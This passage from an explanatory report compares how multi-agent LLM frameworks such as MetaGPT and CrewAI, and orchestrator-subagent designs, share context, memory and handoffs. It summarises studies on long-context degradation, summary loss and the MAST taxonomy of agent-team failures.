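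The self-organising teams had a median of 19 failed tests per run, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks. Their agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's files, and started tasks before the code those tasks depended on was ready. These conflicts occurred even though the self-organising teams exchanged more messages. At the median, they took longer than a single agent, while the teams with assigned tasks were 1.36 times as fast as a single agent.

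MetaGPT's project manager assigns each code file in advance, so the standard team resembles the more reliable arrangement. However, with fixed assignments, nobody takes over from a slow agent. The teams with assigned tasks waited a median of 2.64 seconds per round for their slowest member, compared with 1.42 seconds for the other teams.

### Letting information flow back

MetaGPT's one-way sequence reduces conflicts between versions, but it also limits what agents can learn from later stages. Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, used MetaGPT to compare three ways of organising the work:

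- In *Waterfall*, each stage hands its results to the next and nothing goes back.
- In the *V-model*, each stage of development has a matching stage of testing.
- In *Agile*, the team goes through design, coding and testing in short cycles and revises its work each time.

The researchers ran 11 small projects, such as a Snake game and an expense tracker, under each process with four language models, for a total of 132 runs.

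| Median per project | Waterfall | V-model | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (seconds) | 118 | 226 | 450 |
| Files | 13 | 19 | 37 |
| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 |
| Manual tests failed | 100% | 90% | 40% |

Waterfall used the fewest tokens, roughly half as many as Agile, but the typical Waterfall program failed every manual test. The models were small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-4o mini, so stronger models might fail less often under any of the three processes.

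Ha and colleagues call Agile's advantage in quality tentative. If the process made no difference to the failure rate, differences at least this large would still appear about 4% of the time (p = 0.041). That is just below the usual 5% threshold, and the researchers also tested several other measures.

If the advantage is real, Agile agents may do better because they learn from test results that Waterfall agents never get to use, or because they get more attempts and more computing time. The study can't separate these explanations, because every extra cycle adds both test results and computing time. Agile also involves the most revision, so its agents are the most likely to work from an outdated design.

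### The project today

MetaGPT remains well known. It had about 68,300 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *MetaGPT by FoundationAgents* on the tracking site SourcePulse. Development of the open-source version has slowed. The latest change to the code was on 4 October 2025, according to *MetaGPT open source analysis* by the tracker RepoPi. DeepWisdom launched its commercial product MGX in February 2025.

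DeepWisdom's manual describes the simulated software company as a "laboratory project" meant to show what the framework can do, not to solve practical problems in production. Developers can still use the pool and subscriptions to build other teams, but they have to decide which agents read which messages.

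## CrewAI: task results passed forward and a common memory

CrewAI agents mostly read each other's finished results rather than their conversations. Developers can increase sharing by letting agents delegate work and ask each other questions, or by turning on a memory that the whole crew can search and that lasts between runs.

### From one task to the next

Each agent in a crew has a role, a goal and a "backstory", a short text about its experience and working style. Each task has a description of the work and the expected output. In the sequential process, each task also has an assigned agent, and the crew works through the tasks in order.

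When an agent finishes a task, CrewAI automatically passes the output to the next task. It stores the messages from the agent's work separately. In the to-do team, the tester would read the code and note the programmer delivered, but would see the database password only if the programmer included it in that output.

CrewAI's guides are unclear about whether a task receives the results of all earlier tasks or only the previous one. The guide to tasks mentions passing results only to the next task, while the guide to sequential processes refers to the outcomes of "preceding tasks". If the tester needs the planner's specification as well as the code, the safest option is to name both the planning and coding tasks in the "context" setting.

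Giving the same setting an empty list isolates a task from all earlier outputs, according to *Task API and process types*, a third-party guide. The guide also warns that if three agents research different markets in parallel and the developer forgets to list their tasks in this setting, the agent that summarises the research receives none of it.

Context only flows forward, because CrewAI rejects a context list that names a later task. If the tester finds a bug, the developer can fix it in the same run only if another programming task follows the test.

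In an example from CrewAI's *Collaboration*, an editor agent receives the draft of an article but not the research behind it, so it can't check whether the draft reports the research correctly.

Developers can also add a "guardrail", a check that an output must pass before the next task receives it. If the output fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, up to three times by default. A guardrail can be ordinary code or a written description that a model applies. A written description is applied by the agent's own model, so it may accept a mistake that model just made.

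### What a delegating agent passes on

An agent with delegation turned on gets two extra tools, one for giving a coworker a task and one for asking a coworker a question. Each tool has fields for the task or question, the coworker's name and context. In a copy of CrewAI's test code on the site Glama, the first tool's instructions begin "Delegate a specific task to one of the following coworkers" and then list their names.

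The delegating agent's model writes the context field, so what it shares can change from one run to the next. An agent that delegates testing might pass on the rule about empty titles and leave out the programmer's claim that deletion works, or do the reverse. When the developer instead lists tasks in the "context" setting, the tester receives the results of the same tasks every time.

With delegation turned on, an agent that lacks a fact can ask another agent for it. The tester could ask the planner whether a task may have an empty title, for example, which an agent in MetaGPT's standard sequence can't do. But agents may ask too many questions or pass the same work back and forth. CrewAI recommends writing clearer task descriptions to reduce the questions, and turning off delegation for specialists to prevent the back-and-forth.

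In the hierarchical process, a manager agent coordinates the crew and delegates work to the specialists. The test code shows that the manager can reach every agent if the task isn't assigned to one, but only the assigned agent if it is. When the specialists can't delegate, they depend on the manager to pass on what they need from each other.

This arrangement fails if the manager can't find its coworkers. In *Hierarchical Process*, a thread on CrewAI's forum, one user reported that the manager's list of coworkers often isn't filled in when developers define the crew in a configuration file. Another pointed out that the manager's model has to reproduce each name correctly. CrewAI's tests partly cover the second problem by checking that delegation still works when role names contain stray spaces or unusual capitalization.

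### How the memory works

CrewAI once had separate stores for short-term memory, long-term memory and facts about particular people or things. CrewAI's *Memory* describes the single system that replaced them. *CrewAI Memory*, a review of the source code from May 2026, found that the program matched this description.

When a developer turns memory on for a crew, saving and searching happen automatically:

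1. After each task, a model splits the output into separate facts.
2. The model gives each fact categories, an importance score from 0 to 1, and a "scope", which is a place in a tree of topics similar to folders on a computer.
3. CrewAI compares the new fact with stored ones. If it finds a close match (a similarity above 0.85), a model chooses whether to keep, update or delete the old record and whether to add the new one.
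4. Before the next task, CrewAI searches the memory for relevant facts and inserts them into the agent's prompt.

In May 2026, CrewAI used GPT-4o mini for this sorting by default. It made GPT-6 Luna its default model "everywhere" in November, according to Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026).

By default, the search ranks stored facts by this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × importance

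Similarity measures how close a stored fact is in meaning to the search query. Recency is 0.5^(age in days / 30), so it starts at 1 and halves every 30 days. Developers can change the weights and the 30-day period. The score does not measure whether a fact is true, and a fact never loses more than 0.3 points through age.

All agents in a crew share its memory unless the developer gives an agent its own. The developer can restrict an agent to one scope, such as "/agent/researcher", or let it read several scopes without writing to them. These limits apply only to that agent. Other agents can still find its notes by searching the same memory from the top of the scope tree, which covers every branch.

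A developer can hide a fact by marking it as private and labeling it with a source, such as a user's name. Only searches with the same source, and administrator searches that explicitly include private records, will then find it. Until October 2026, a bug let every search find private facts that had no source label.

The programmer's mistaken note can also reach the tester through memory. Suppose the programmer saves the code to a file, and the developer gives the tester that file and an empty context list. CrewAI no longer passes on the note itself, but the memory may have stored "deletion works" as a fact after the programming task, and the search before the testing task could add it to the tester's prompt. The developer also has to separate the tester's memory to keep the tester's judgment independent.

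CrewAI stores the memory in a folder on disk, so it also remains after the run ends. Developers can browse the records from the command line and erase all of them or a single branch.

### Flows and their shared state

In CrewAI, a flow is an outer program that can start crews. CrewAI's *Flows* describes it as event-driven, meaning that one step can start when another finishes. The steps share a "state", a set of values that each step can read and change. CrewAI passes the state from step to step automatically and can save it for later runs if the developer turns this on.

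The state can be a loose collection of values or a form with fixed fields, such as "user request" and "final report". Fixed fields catch some errors, such as a step storing text where the form requires a number, but not a wrong value of the right type.

The flow's code controls the state, so an agent sees a value from it only if that code puts the value into the agent's context. A developer could run the programmer and the tester as two crews in one flow and give the tester's crew only the specification and the finished program. CrewAI also advises developers to "[s]tore only what you need to persist between steps".

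Flows also have a memory, but a flow's code has to call it explicitly to save or search for facts. State and memory handle corrections differently. When a step overwrites a field in the state, all later steps get the new value. A memory can contain several statements about the same thing, and a search may return more than one of them.

### An illustration: the wrong library version

In this invented example, a crew with memory turned on has a researcher, a programmer and a tester. The to-do application needs a data storage library called TaskStore. The library's current version is 3.0, but the researcher reports that it is 2.1. Version 2.1 works but lacks a security fix.

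An error can spread through task outputs. CrewAI passes the researcher's report to the programmer, who writes the code for version 2.1. The tester receives the code, installs that version and runs the tests. They all pass because the code is compatible with version 2.1. The tester could find the error only by looking up the current version, which it hasn't been asked to do.

In the same run, the crew stores "The current version of TaskStore is 2.1" in memory after the research task and "The to-do application uses TaskStore 2.1" after the programming task. Both statements may appear in the tester's prompt. They look like agreement between two agents, but the programmer only repeated what the researcher had reported.

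*Through memory in a later run.* Thirty days later, the developer uses the same crew to build a calendar. Before the researcher looks anything up, its prompt may already contain the old statement about TaskStore. Suppose the statement has a similarity of 0.8 to the new search and an importance of 0.5. Its score was 0.80 on the first day:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80

Its score is 0.65 after 30 days and about 0.54 after 90 days, and it never falls below 0.50. If few other facts in the memory are about TaskStore, the statement could stay near the top of the results indefinitely.

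The researcher may still check the version and get it right. Experiments have measured how often agents repeat such errors, but in other kinds of agent teams.

Suppose the researcher does check, and the crew stores the correction "TaskStore is now at version 3.0". If CrewAI finds this similar enough to the old statement, the model can update or delete the old one. Otherwise both remain. If the two had the same similarity and importance, the correction would rank first, at 0.80 against 0.65. But the old statement would rank first if its importance were 0.9, giving it a score of 0.73, and the correction had a similarity of 0.6 and an importance of 0.3, giving it 0.66.

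The second stored fact, that the to-do application uses version 2.1, is harder to clean up because it is true. A model that compares it with the correction has no reason to delete it, but a programmer who reads it during a later project may take 2.1 as the crew's standard choice.

The developer's best chance to stop the error is before the programmer reads it. A guardrail written in code could look up the current version in the library's official listing and reject the researcher's report. A guardrail that only asks the researcher's model whether the report seems accurate might approve it.

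Repeating the lookup also helps only if it gets fresh data. CrewAI can cache tool results, so a repeated request returns the stored answer instead of running the tool again. If the researcher's mistake came from an outdated search result, the cache could give the next agent the same result. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that this caching, previously on by default, became optional in July 2026.

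### How much a crew shares by default

| Type of sharing | Default | What the developer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Task outputs | On: each output goes to the next task | Name particular tasks, or none |
| Delegation and questions | Off | Turn on for individual agents, or appoint a manager |
| Crew memory | Off | Turn on for the crew, then limit it by agent or scope |
| Flow state | On between the steps of a flow | Choose the values, and save them for later runs |
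| Cached tool results | Off since July 2026 | Turn on |

With these settings, agents in a crew pass results forward and share little else, so Song's statement that these frameworks maximise sharing doesn't describe such a crew. The statement is more accurate when a developer turns on memory without limits, because every agent can then receive facts from every earlier task, including those in previous runs.

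It also has some basis in how CrewAI has presented itself. In 2024, CrewAI's *Collaboration Fundamentals* described information sharing as a feature that "[e]nsures all agents are well-informed". The current collaboration guide no longer uses that wording and concentrates on delegation and questions. But its troubleshooting advice still treats agents that "work in isolation" as a problem and recommends turning on delegation, even though a developer may want an independent reviewer to work that way.

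CrewAI's documentation explains these settings in detail but gives little evidence of how they affect reliability. The collaboration guide says that agents with memory "improve their delegation decisions over time" but gives no measurements to support this. The memory guide gives search times, such as about 200 milliseconds for a simple search, but no figures on whether memory makes agents' results more accurate.

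A useful test would give the same crew the same tasks under four conditions, with memory and the passing of task outputs each turned on or off. Each condition would need at least two runs in a row, with a known error planted in some of the first runs. A single run could show whether memory supplies useful facts, but not how long a false one stays in memory.

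## Separate contexts and the dispute over splitting work

AutoGen, MetaGPT and CrewAI mostly pass messages, documents or task results from one working agent to another. Many newer research and coding tools instead send everything through an orchestrator, which gives each subagent an assignment in an isolated context and gets back only a result. In June 2025, Anthropic reported large gains from this design, while Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against splitting work between agents.

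### What a subagent receives and returns

An exchange between an orchestrator and a subagent has four steps:

1. The orchestrator's model writes a brief.
2. The program starts a new agent whose context contains the brief, some standing instructions and tool descriptions, but not the orchestrator's earlier conversation.
3. The subagent works, and its searches, files and false starts pile up in its own context.
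4. The program copies the subagent's final report into the orchestrator's context and leaves out the rest.

These exchanges are short. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed recorded sessions of two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Over 2,546 calls to subagents, the brief came to about 2,640 characters (roughly 400 words) and the report to about 5,050 (roughly 800 words).

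In the to-do project, a subagent looking for a storage library might read 30 web pages and report one paragraph that names a library and its version. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but if the version is wrong, the orchestrator doesn't have the pages to check it against.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that analyses the user's question, makes a plan and starts several subagents, which search in parallel for different parts of the answer. Another agent then adds citations. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's posts, the lead agent saves its plan outside its context at the start, because the program cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. Anthropic sees the brevity of the subagents' reports as an advantage. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* highlights the company's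 description of search as a form of compression, in which each subagent condenses its findings for the lead agent.

The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's internal tests, a Claude Opus 4 agent leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 10% to 19% would count the same as one from 50% to 95%. A language model graded the answers.

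The team also used far more tokens. According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Evaluating the hype*, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The 90.2% gain may owe more to the extra tokens than to the separate contexts, but Anthropic's comparison can't isolate either effect.

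Anthropic recommended the design only for certain tasks. It warned that the design works poorly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work, which it said was true of most coding tasks.

Coding tools use subagents anyway, but often only to gather information. Claude Code's "Explore" subagent, which reads through a project's code, has run on a smaller, faster model since October 2025, according to a post on programmer Simon Willison's blog. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts subagents that can't communicate with one another with agent teams, which work on code in parallel and have to pass quality checks.

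In one analysis of 7,244 sessions, only 563 (7.8%) started a subagent. Those sessions usually started one subagent at a time, and no subagent started another.

### Cognition's argument

Cognition's essay, "Don't Build Multi-Agents", appeared the day before Anthropic's post. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, quotes the essay's first principle: "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the complete record of an agent's work, including the files it read, the questions it asked and the answers it got. Cognition therefore asked for even more sharing than AutoGen's group chat provides. The second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

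jxnl (2025), in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, interviewed the essay's author, Walden Yan. Yan's argument has five parts:

1. An agent can take account only of what is in its context.
2. When agents act, they make decisions that nobody writes down, such as which coding style to use or how to handle an unusual case.
3. A brief leaves out some of the decisions already made. Copying the user's original request into every brief doesn't solve this, as *Cognition / Devin* notes, because later conversation and tool results also shape what the task means.
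4. Agents that work at the same time can't see each other's new decisions, even if each one started with the full history.
5. When these decisions conflict, the parts don't fit together, and the agent that combines them has to sort out the mismatch.

In Yan's example, two subagents build a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One builds the background and pipes, and the other builds the bird. The background looks like a Super Mario game, and the bird looks as if it belongs in a different game.

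The same thing can happen when both agents do competent work. Suppose one subagent writes the to-do application's storage and another writes its screen. The storage moves each finished task to a separate list, but the screen is designed to show a single list in which finished tasks have a tick. Each part passes its own tests, but when the orchestrator joins them, a task disappears from the screen as soon as the user ticks it off.

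Sharing more at the start wouldn't have prevented this, because neither decision existed yet. The agents could have avoided the conflict by working one after the other, or the planner could have fixed the storage format in advance. Yan also regards planning as a way to manage context, since it settles the structure before work begins. Mieczkowski and colleagues' tests support this part of the argument. Agents in self-organising teams overwrote each other's files, and those teams did worse than teams with assigned tasks.

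The argument is weaker for tasks that involve little building. Two subagents that search different websites don't have to agree on a storage format. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* found common ground between the two companies: systems that mainly read are easier to divide among agents than systems that mainly write. Yan made a similar distinction, noting that the designers of Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding tool, restricted subagents to reading. Even subagents that only read can return contradictory findings, and the main agent may lack the context to tell which is right.

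Yan prefers a single line of work, in which one agent continues from everything that came before. On a long task, the history eventually becomes too long for the model, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out the important parts and pass those on. But the next agent then depends again on a summary that may leave something out, which is the problem Yan's argument started from.

Cognition's advice is almost the opposite of Song's principle that restricting information makes results more reliable. But Song was writing about agents that check work, and Yan about agents that build it.

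### What the two companies said next

On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for some purposes. Yan explains on Cognition's blog that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works. In these systems, only one agent at a time makes changes, and the others contribute intelligence.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three such arrangements. In one, a review agent checks Devin's code without seeing the conversation that produced it.

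In another, a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one on difficult points. Cognition found that giving the stronger model the cheaper model's full context worked best, because a selection might leave out something important. The main difficulty was getting the cheaper model to consult the stronger one at the right times and about the right things. Cognition's own model SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at this, and pairs of strong models from different companies did better.

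The third arrangement comes closest to what Yan had opposed. A manager agent divides a large project among several copies of Devin, which work in parallel on separate virtual machines, and then combines their results. Because these agents write code at the same time, the rule about one writer can hold only within each agent's part of the project. Cognition has not yet solved the problem of how one agent should report a discovery that ought to change what the others are doing. This problem is the fourth part of Yan's original argument.

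Anthropic continued to advise using multiple agents selectively. In a guide summarised by gu-log, it lists three situations in which they do better than a single agent: when irrelevant material would clutter a single context, when work can run in parallel, and when agents need to specialise. ZenML notes that Anthropic has also begun testing a feature that lets smaller models consult larger ones.

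The two companies now disagree less about the design than their titles from 2025 suggest. It is still uncertain how much work divides cleanly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that large gains come only on tasks whose parts need little shared context. It says most economically relevant tasks will probably meet this condition, but calls the actual proportion an open problem.

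### How well models use long inputs

If models read long inputs as accurately as short ones, a subagent's fresh context would have no advantage in accuracy. Several studies from 2025 found that they don't. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, summarise three of them:

- Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short inputs. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.
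- Kelly Hong and colleagues at the company Chroma found that 18 models got worse as inputs grew, though by different amounts on different tasks.
- Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length even when the model had located the relevant passage.

In 2026, Anchan and Sen tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on 100 arithmetic problems with increasing amounts of irrelevant text in front of them. The model tried each problem twice at every length. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with no extra text and 6% wrong with about 63,000 tokens in the context, which is practically no change.

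But the instructions at the top of the context also asked for a specially formatted final line. The model never left this line out when the input was short, but left it out in 51 cases (25.5%) when the input was longest. In 47 of those cases the number was still right, though a program that reads only the formatted line would have counted all 51 as failures. The effect of a long context therefore depends on what the agent has to remember, and an agent may still calculate correctly after it has stopped following an early instruction.

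The decline was much steeper when every step depended on earlier ones. Anchan and Sen had the same model update an account balance over a long list of transactions, some of which referred back to earlier entries. It got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context was below 2,000 tokens and about 71% wrong above 36,000. Part of the increase came from earlier mistakes, because one wrong balance made later percentage fees wrong too. On steps without this problem, the failure rate still rose from 2.1% to 68.2%.

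He found a related pattern in 600 runs of a research agent that searched the web and chose which pages to open. When its context held 200 to 400 links, 22% of its choices came from the ten newest, compared with the 4% expected from random choice. He attributes this to crowding, but the newest links may have been the most useful, since the agent had just searched for what it needed next.

### Why a message can't contain more than its source

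Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a mathematical case for a single agent. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C the full context available to one agent, and M the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of C. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the answer and the context, meaning how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, which is three bits of uncertainty. If the context leaves only one possible answer and the message leaves two, the context supplies three bits and the message supplies two. A reader cannot recover the missing bit from the message alone.

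Tran and Kiela also show that the lowest error rate an agent with the full context can achieve can't be higher than the team's. The agent could write the same messages to itself and then answer from them using the best possible method.

The proof assumes that the messages come only from C and that the single agent makes full use of C. Anthropic's research subagents bring in web pages that weren't in the lead agent's context, so their reports can add information. The inequality would apply to a single agent that had all those pages in its context, but they may be more than the model can accept or use well.

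Long inputs undermine the second condition. If the single agent uses only a degraded version of the context, the inequality no longer guarantees that this version is better than the messages. Several agents that each read a short section carefully could produce notes more useful than one agent's poor reading of the whole.

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require several facts to answer. They used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A team had to divide its allowance among its members. The table gives average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions.

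| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either kind of system. From 1,000 tokens on, the single agent had the highest average, but by 10,000 tokens it was barely ahead of some of the teams.

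In the teams that caught up, several agents worked on the whole question. These teams used debate, parallel roles or an "ensemble" that picked the best of several independent answers (42.0%). The two designs that split the question into parts stayed further behind. This fits the argument about lost information, because an agent that gets only part of a question depends on another agent's account of the rest. It also counts against a general rule that agents work better when they are given less information.

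One of the exceptions was MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. A prompt that told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

The token limits were also only maximums. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a single agent averaged between 217 and 286 tokens of visible thinking per question, depending on which system got the question right. Working as a sequential team, it averaged roughly twice as many. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered more possible answers but drifted from the question more often.

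To see when a team might win, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent did better than the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the words with random ones, but worse when they replaced 70%. Masking words with a blank symbol had a similar effect. Both systems received the damaged text, so the team had no extra information and must have made better use of what remained.

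Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic reduced the single agent's lead but didn't eliminate it. This case is the most relevant to shared context, because other agents' messages are usually more like irrelevant sentences than mostly random words. The experiment had no tools and no long history of work, so it provides little evidence about a coding agent that has been running for hours.

### When a fresh start is worth the handoff

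Anchan and Sen built a model to find the point at which splitting a task between agents becomes worthwhile. The model compares an "attention tax", the extra mistakes a single agent makes as its context grows, with a "handoff tax", the information a team can lose because each new agent starts from a note that may leave something out.

The model treats a task as a chain of L steps. If a step fails with probability ε, its cost is g = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when failures are rare. Using the logarithm means that the costs of the steps add up, and a lower total corresponds to a higher chance of completing the whole task. The other quantities are:

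- c₀, the length of the task description in tokens
- k, the number of tokens that each step adds to the context
- s, the length of a handoff note
- h, the handoff tax

At step t, the single agent reads c₀ + kt tokens. An agent that has just taken over reads the description, the note and one step, or c₀ + s + k tokens. The attention tax at that step is the difference in cost:

aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

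If a new agent takes over after every step, the team does better when the attention taxes from step 2 to step L add up to more than L − 1 handoff taxes. If each extra token in the context raises the cost of a step by a fixed amount λ, this happens when:

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In Anchan and Sen's example, each transaction in an account adds 400 tokens, a note is 300 tokens long, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02, so each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 2%. The right-hand side comes to 21.5, so a team does better from 22 transactions. If h rises to 0.05, the team does better only from 52. If a longer context doesn't hurt performance, λ is zero and a team never does better than a single agent, which matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

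Handing over after every step is usually wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent in this model is about √(2h / λk), which is between four and five transactions in the example.

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on the account task with gpt-oss-20b. In the team, each agent processed five transactions and wrote a note for the next. The researchers first measured the two taxes in separate runs. From these, they predicted that the team would start to win at about 10 transactions, and it did win at all three lengths they tried:

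| Transactions | One agent: final balance correct | Team: final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

With 100 transactions, the single agent also read about ten times as many tokens (2 million compared with 200,000) because it reread its growing history at every step.

The experiment gives better evidence for the attention tax than for the handoff tax. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, but the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true value could be zero. The experiment also included no task short enough that the single agent would be expected to win.

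A good note also contained everything the next agent could need, which is unusual. It listed the balance, all amounts on hold and the last 12 transactions, and no transaction referred back more than 12 steps. In the to-do project, nobody knows in advance whether a later agent will need the rule about empty titles. Cognition's argument concerns tasks like this, where the handoff tax is likely to be higher and much harder to measure.

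A single agent can also get this benefit by periodically replacing its history with a note, though it incurs the same loss from the handoff. The model compares long contexts with short ones, so the number of agents matters only because each new agent brings a new context.

### How much summaries lose

A paper by He examines what happens to individual findings when agents summarise them. It measures "yield", the number of findings that reach the agent that writes the final answer.

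The measurements come from the same 600 runs of a research agent. After each search, He checked whether the agent's next turn mentioned a result's address or the distinctive words of its title. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it 57% of the time. When a search returned ten results, it mentioned 3.5 of them on average.

He also found that the chance of the agent ever using a link fell as more links built up in the context, roughly in proportion to b^(−0.34), where b is the number of links. Combining these figures gives a formula for the yield Y of N findings in a system with d levels of agents:

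Y = 0.57^d × 0.94^(d − 1) × N^0.66

The 0.94 is He's estimate, based on annotated runs of several agent teams, of how often a subagent does what its brief asked. For 100 findings, a single agent has a yield of about 12, while an orchestrator with ten subagents, each handling ten findings, has a yield of about 6. Task size affects both systems equally in this formula, so smaller contexts don't make up for the extra summary.

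These numbers probably overstate the harm. The study by He measured how often search results appeared in the same agent's next turn, not how much of a subagent's report an orchestrator used. It counts a result as lost even if the agent was right to ignore it. Some of this loss may therefore be the compression that Anthropic considers the purpose of a subagent. To distinguish harmful loss from useful compression, researchers would have to mark in advance which findings the final answer needs.

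According to He, the advantage of subagents is "integrity", meaning that fewer errors enter the orchestrator's context, where they remain for the rest of the task. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, a single agent that takes in 100 items has a 13% chance of taking in no errors, while an orchestrator that takes in ten reports has an 82% chance. But this comparison holds only if a report on ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. It also treats one error as ruining the whole context, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

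Subagents can also save money on large tasks, because no agent has to keep rereading a long history. At equal cost, He estimates that an orchestrator with subagents produces more findings than a single agent once a task involves more than about 400 findings. The median session had only 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex, so most sessions were far too small to benefit.

He also tested whether the tools delegate more as their context fills up, when a fresh context should help most. Instead, each doubling of the tool output in the context lowered the odds of a first delegation by about 3%, and most sessions that used subagents started them early. This pattern may arise partly because the sessions that ran longest without delegating were mostly ones that would never have delegated, but He found no sign that the tools start subagents in response to a long context.

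## Two large studies of how agent teams fail

Most of the experiments described so far compare one team with one or two alternatives. Two studies are much broader. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read the logs of agent teams built with seven frameworks, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AG2, and classified what went wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks to agents arranged in five ways and compared how often they succeeded.

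### Classifying failures from the logs

Cemri and colleagues began with traces of 150 runs and no fixed list of failures. They noted what went wrong in each trace, grouped similar problems and wrote a definition for each group. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, compared their labels and revised the definitions where they disagreed. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

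The resulting list, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. To apply it on a larger scale, the researchers gave the definitions and some examples to o1, an OpenAI model. The model's agreement with the human annotators was 0.77, lower than the annotators' agreement with one another. The dataset now holds more than 1,600 labelled traces.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
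| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification, drifting from the task |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

The most common single failure was an agent repeating a completed step (15.7%), followed by acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when the task was finished (12.4%).

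When MetaGPT and ChatDev used the same model, MetaGPT had far fewer design and misalignment failures but more verification failures. That fits Hong and colleagues' argument that structured documents prevent misunderstandings, though the two frameworks also differ in their roles, prompts and order of work.

### Failures that concern information

Three of the 14 categories are directly about information that fails to reach an agent or has no effect on it, and together they make up less than 6% of failures. Agents lost part of the conversation history in 2.8% of failures, ignored another agent's input in 1.9%, and withheld information in 0.85%.

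In one case of withheld information, a supervisor agent instructed a phone agent to log in to an account. The login required a phone number as the username, but the supervisor had supplied something else. The phone agent had this information but didn't share it, and the supervisor didn't request it. After several attempts, the supervisor gave up.

Both agents contributed to that failure. MAST has a separate category for agents that go ahead without asking for clarification, which accounts for another 6.8% of failures. A programmer who guesses whether a task may have an empty title would belong there. Including this category raises the share of failures about missing information to about 12%.

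None of the 14 categories covers an agent that went wrong because it had read too much. If the tester in the to-do team reads the false note that deletion works and approves the program, an annotator would probably record a verification failure. The annotator can see from the trace that the tester had the note in its context, but not whether the tester would have found the bug without it. Sharing could therefore be harmful even though there is no figure for excess information, and the low figure for missing information is not evidence that agents should share less.

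*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is about agents that act for different people and keep their own private records, whereas Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common orchestrator and workspace. According to the paper, lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps require a shared process, so they don't arise when each agent has its own context. These three make up about a fifth of the failures in MAST's dataset. The claim seems too strong, since an agent working alone can also forget which steps it has done and repeat them. But it is still a reason not to apply MAST's percentages to teams whose agents have separate contexts.

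### From counts to causes

One run can contain several failures, and an early one can cause the rest. If the planner leaves the rule about empty titles out of the specification, the programmer may handle empty titles incorrectly and the tester may check for the wrong behaviour. An annotator could record three failures in three categories, although one extra sentence in the specification might have prevented them all.

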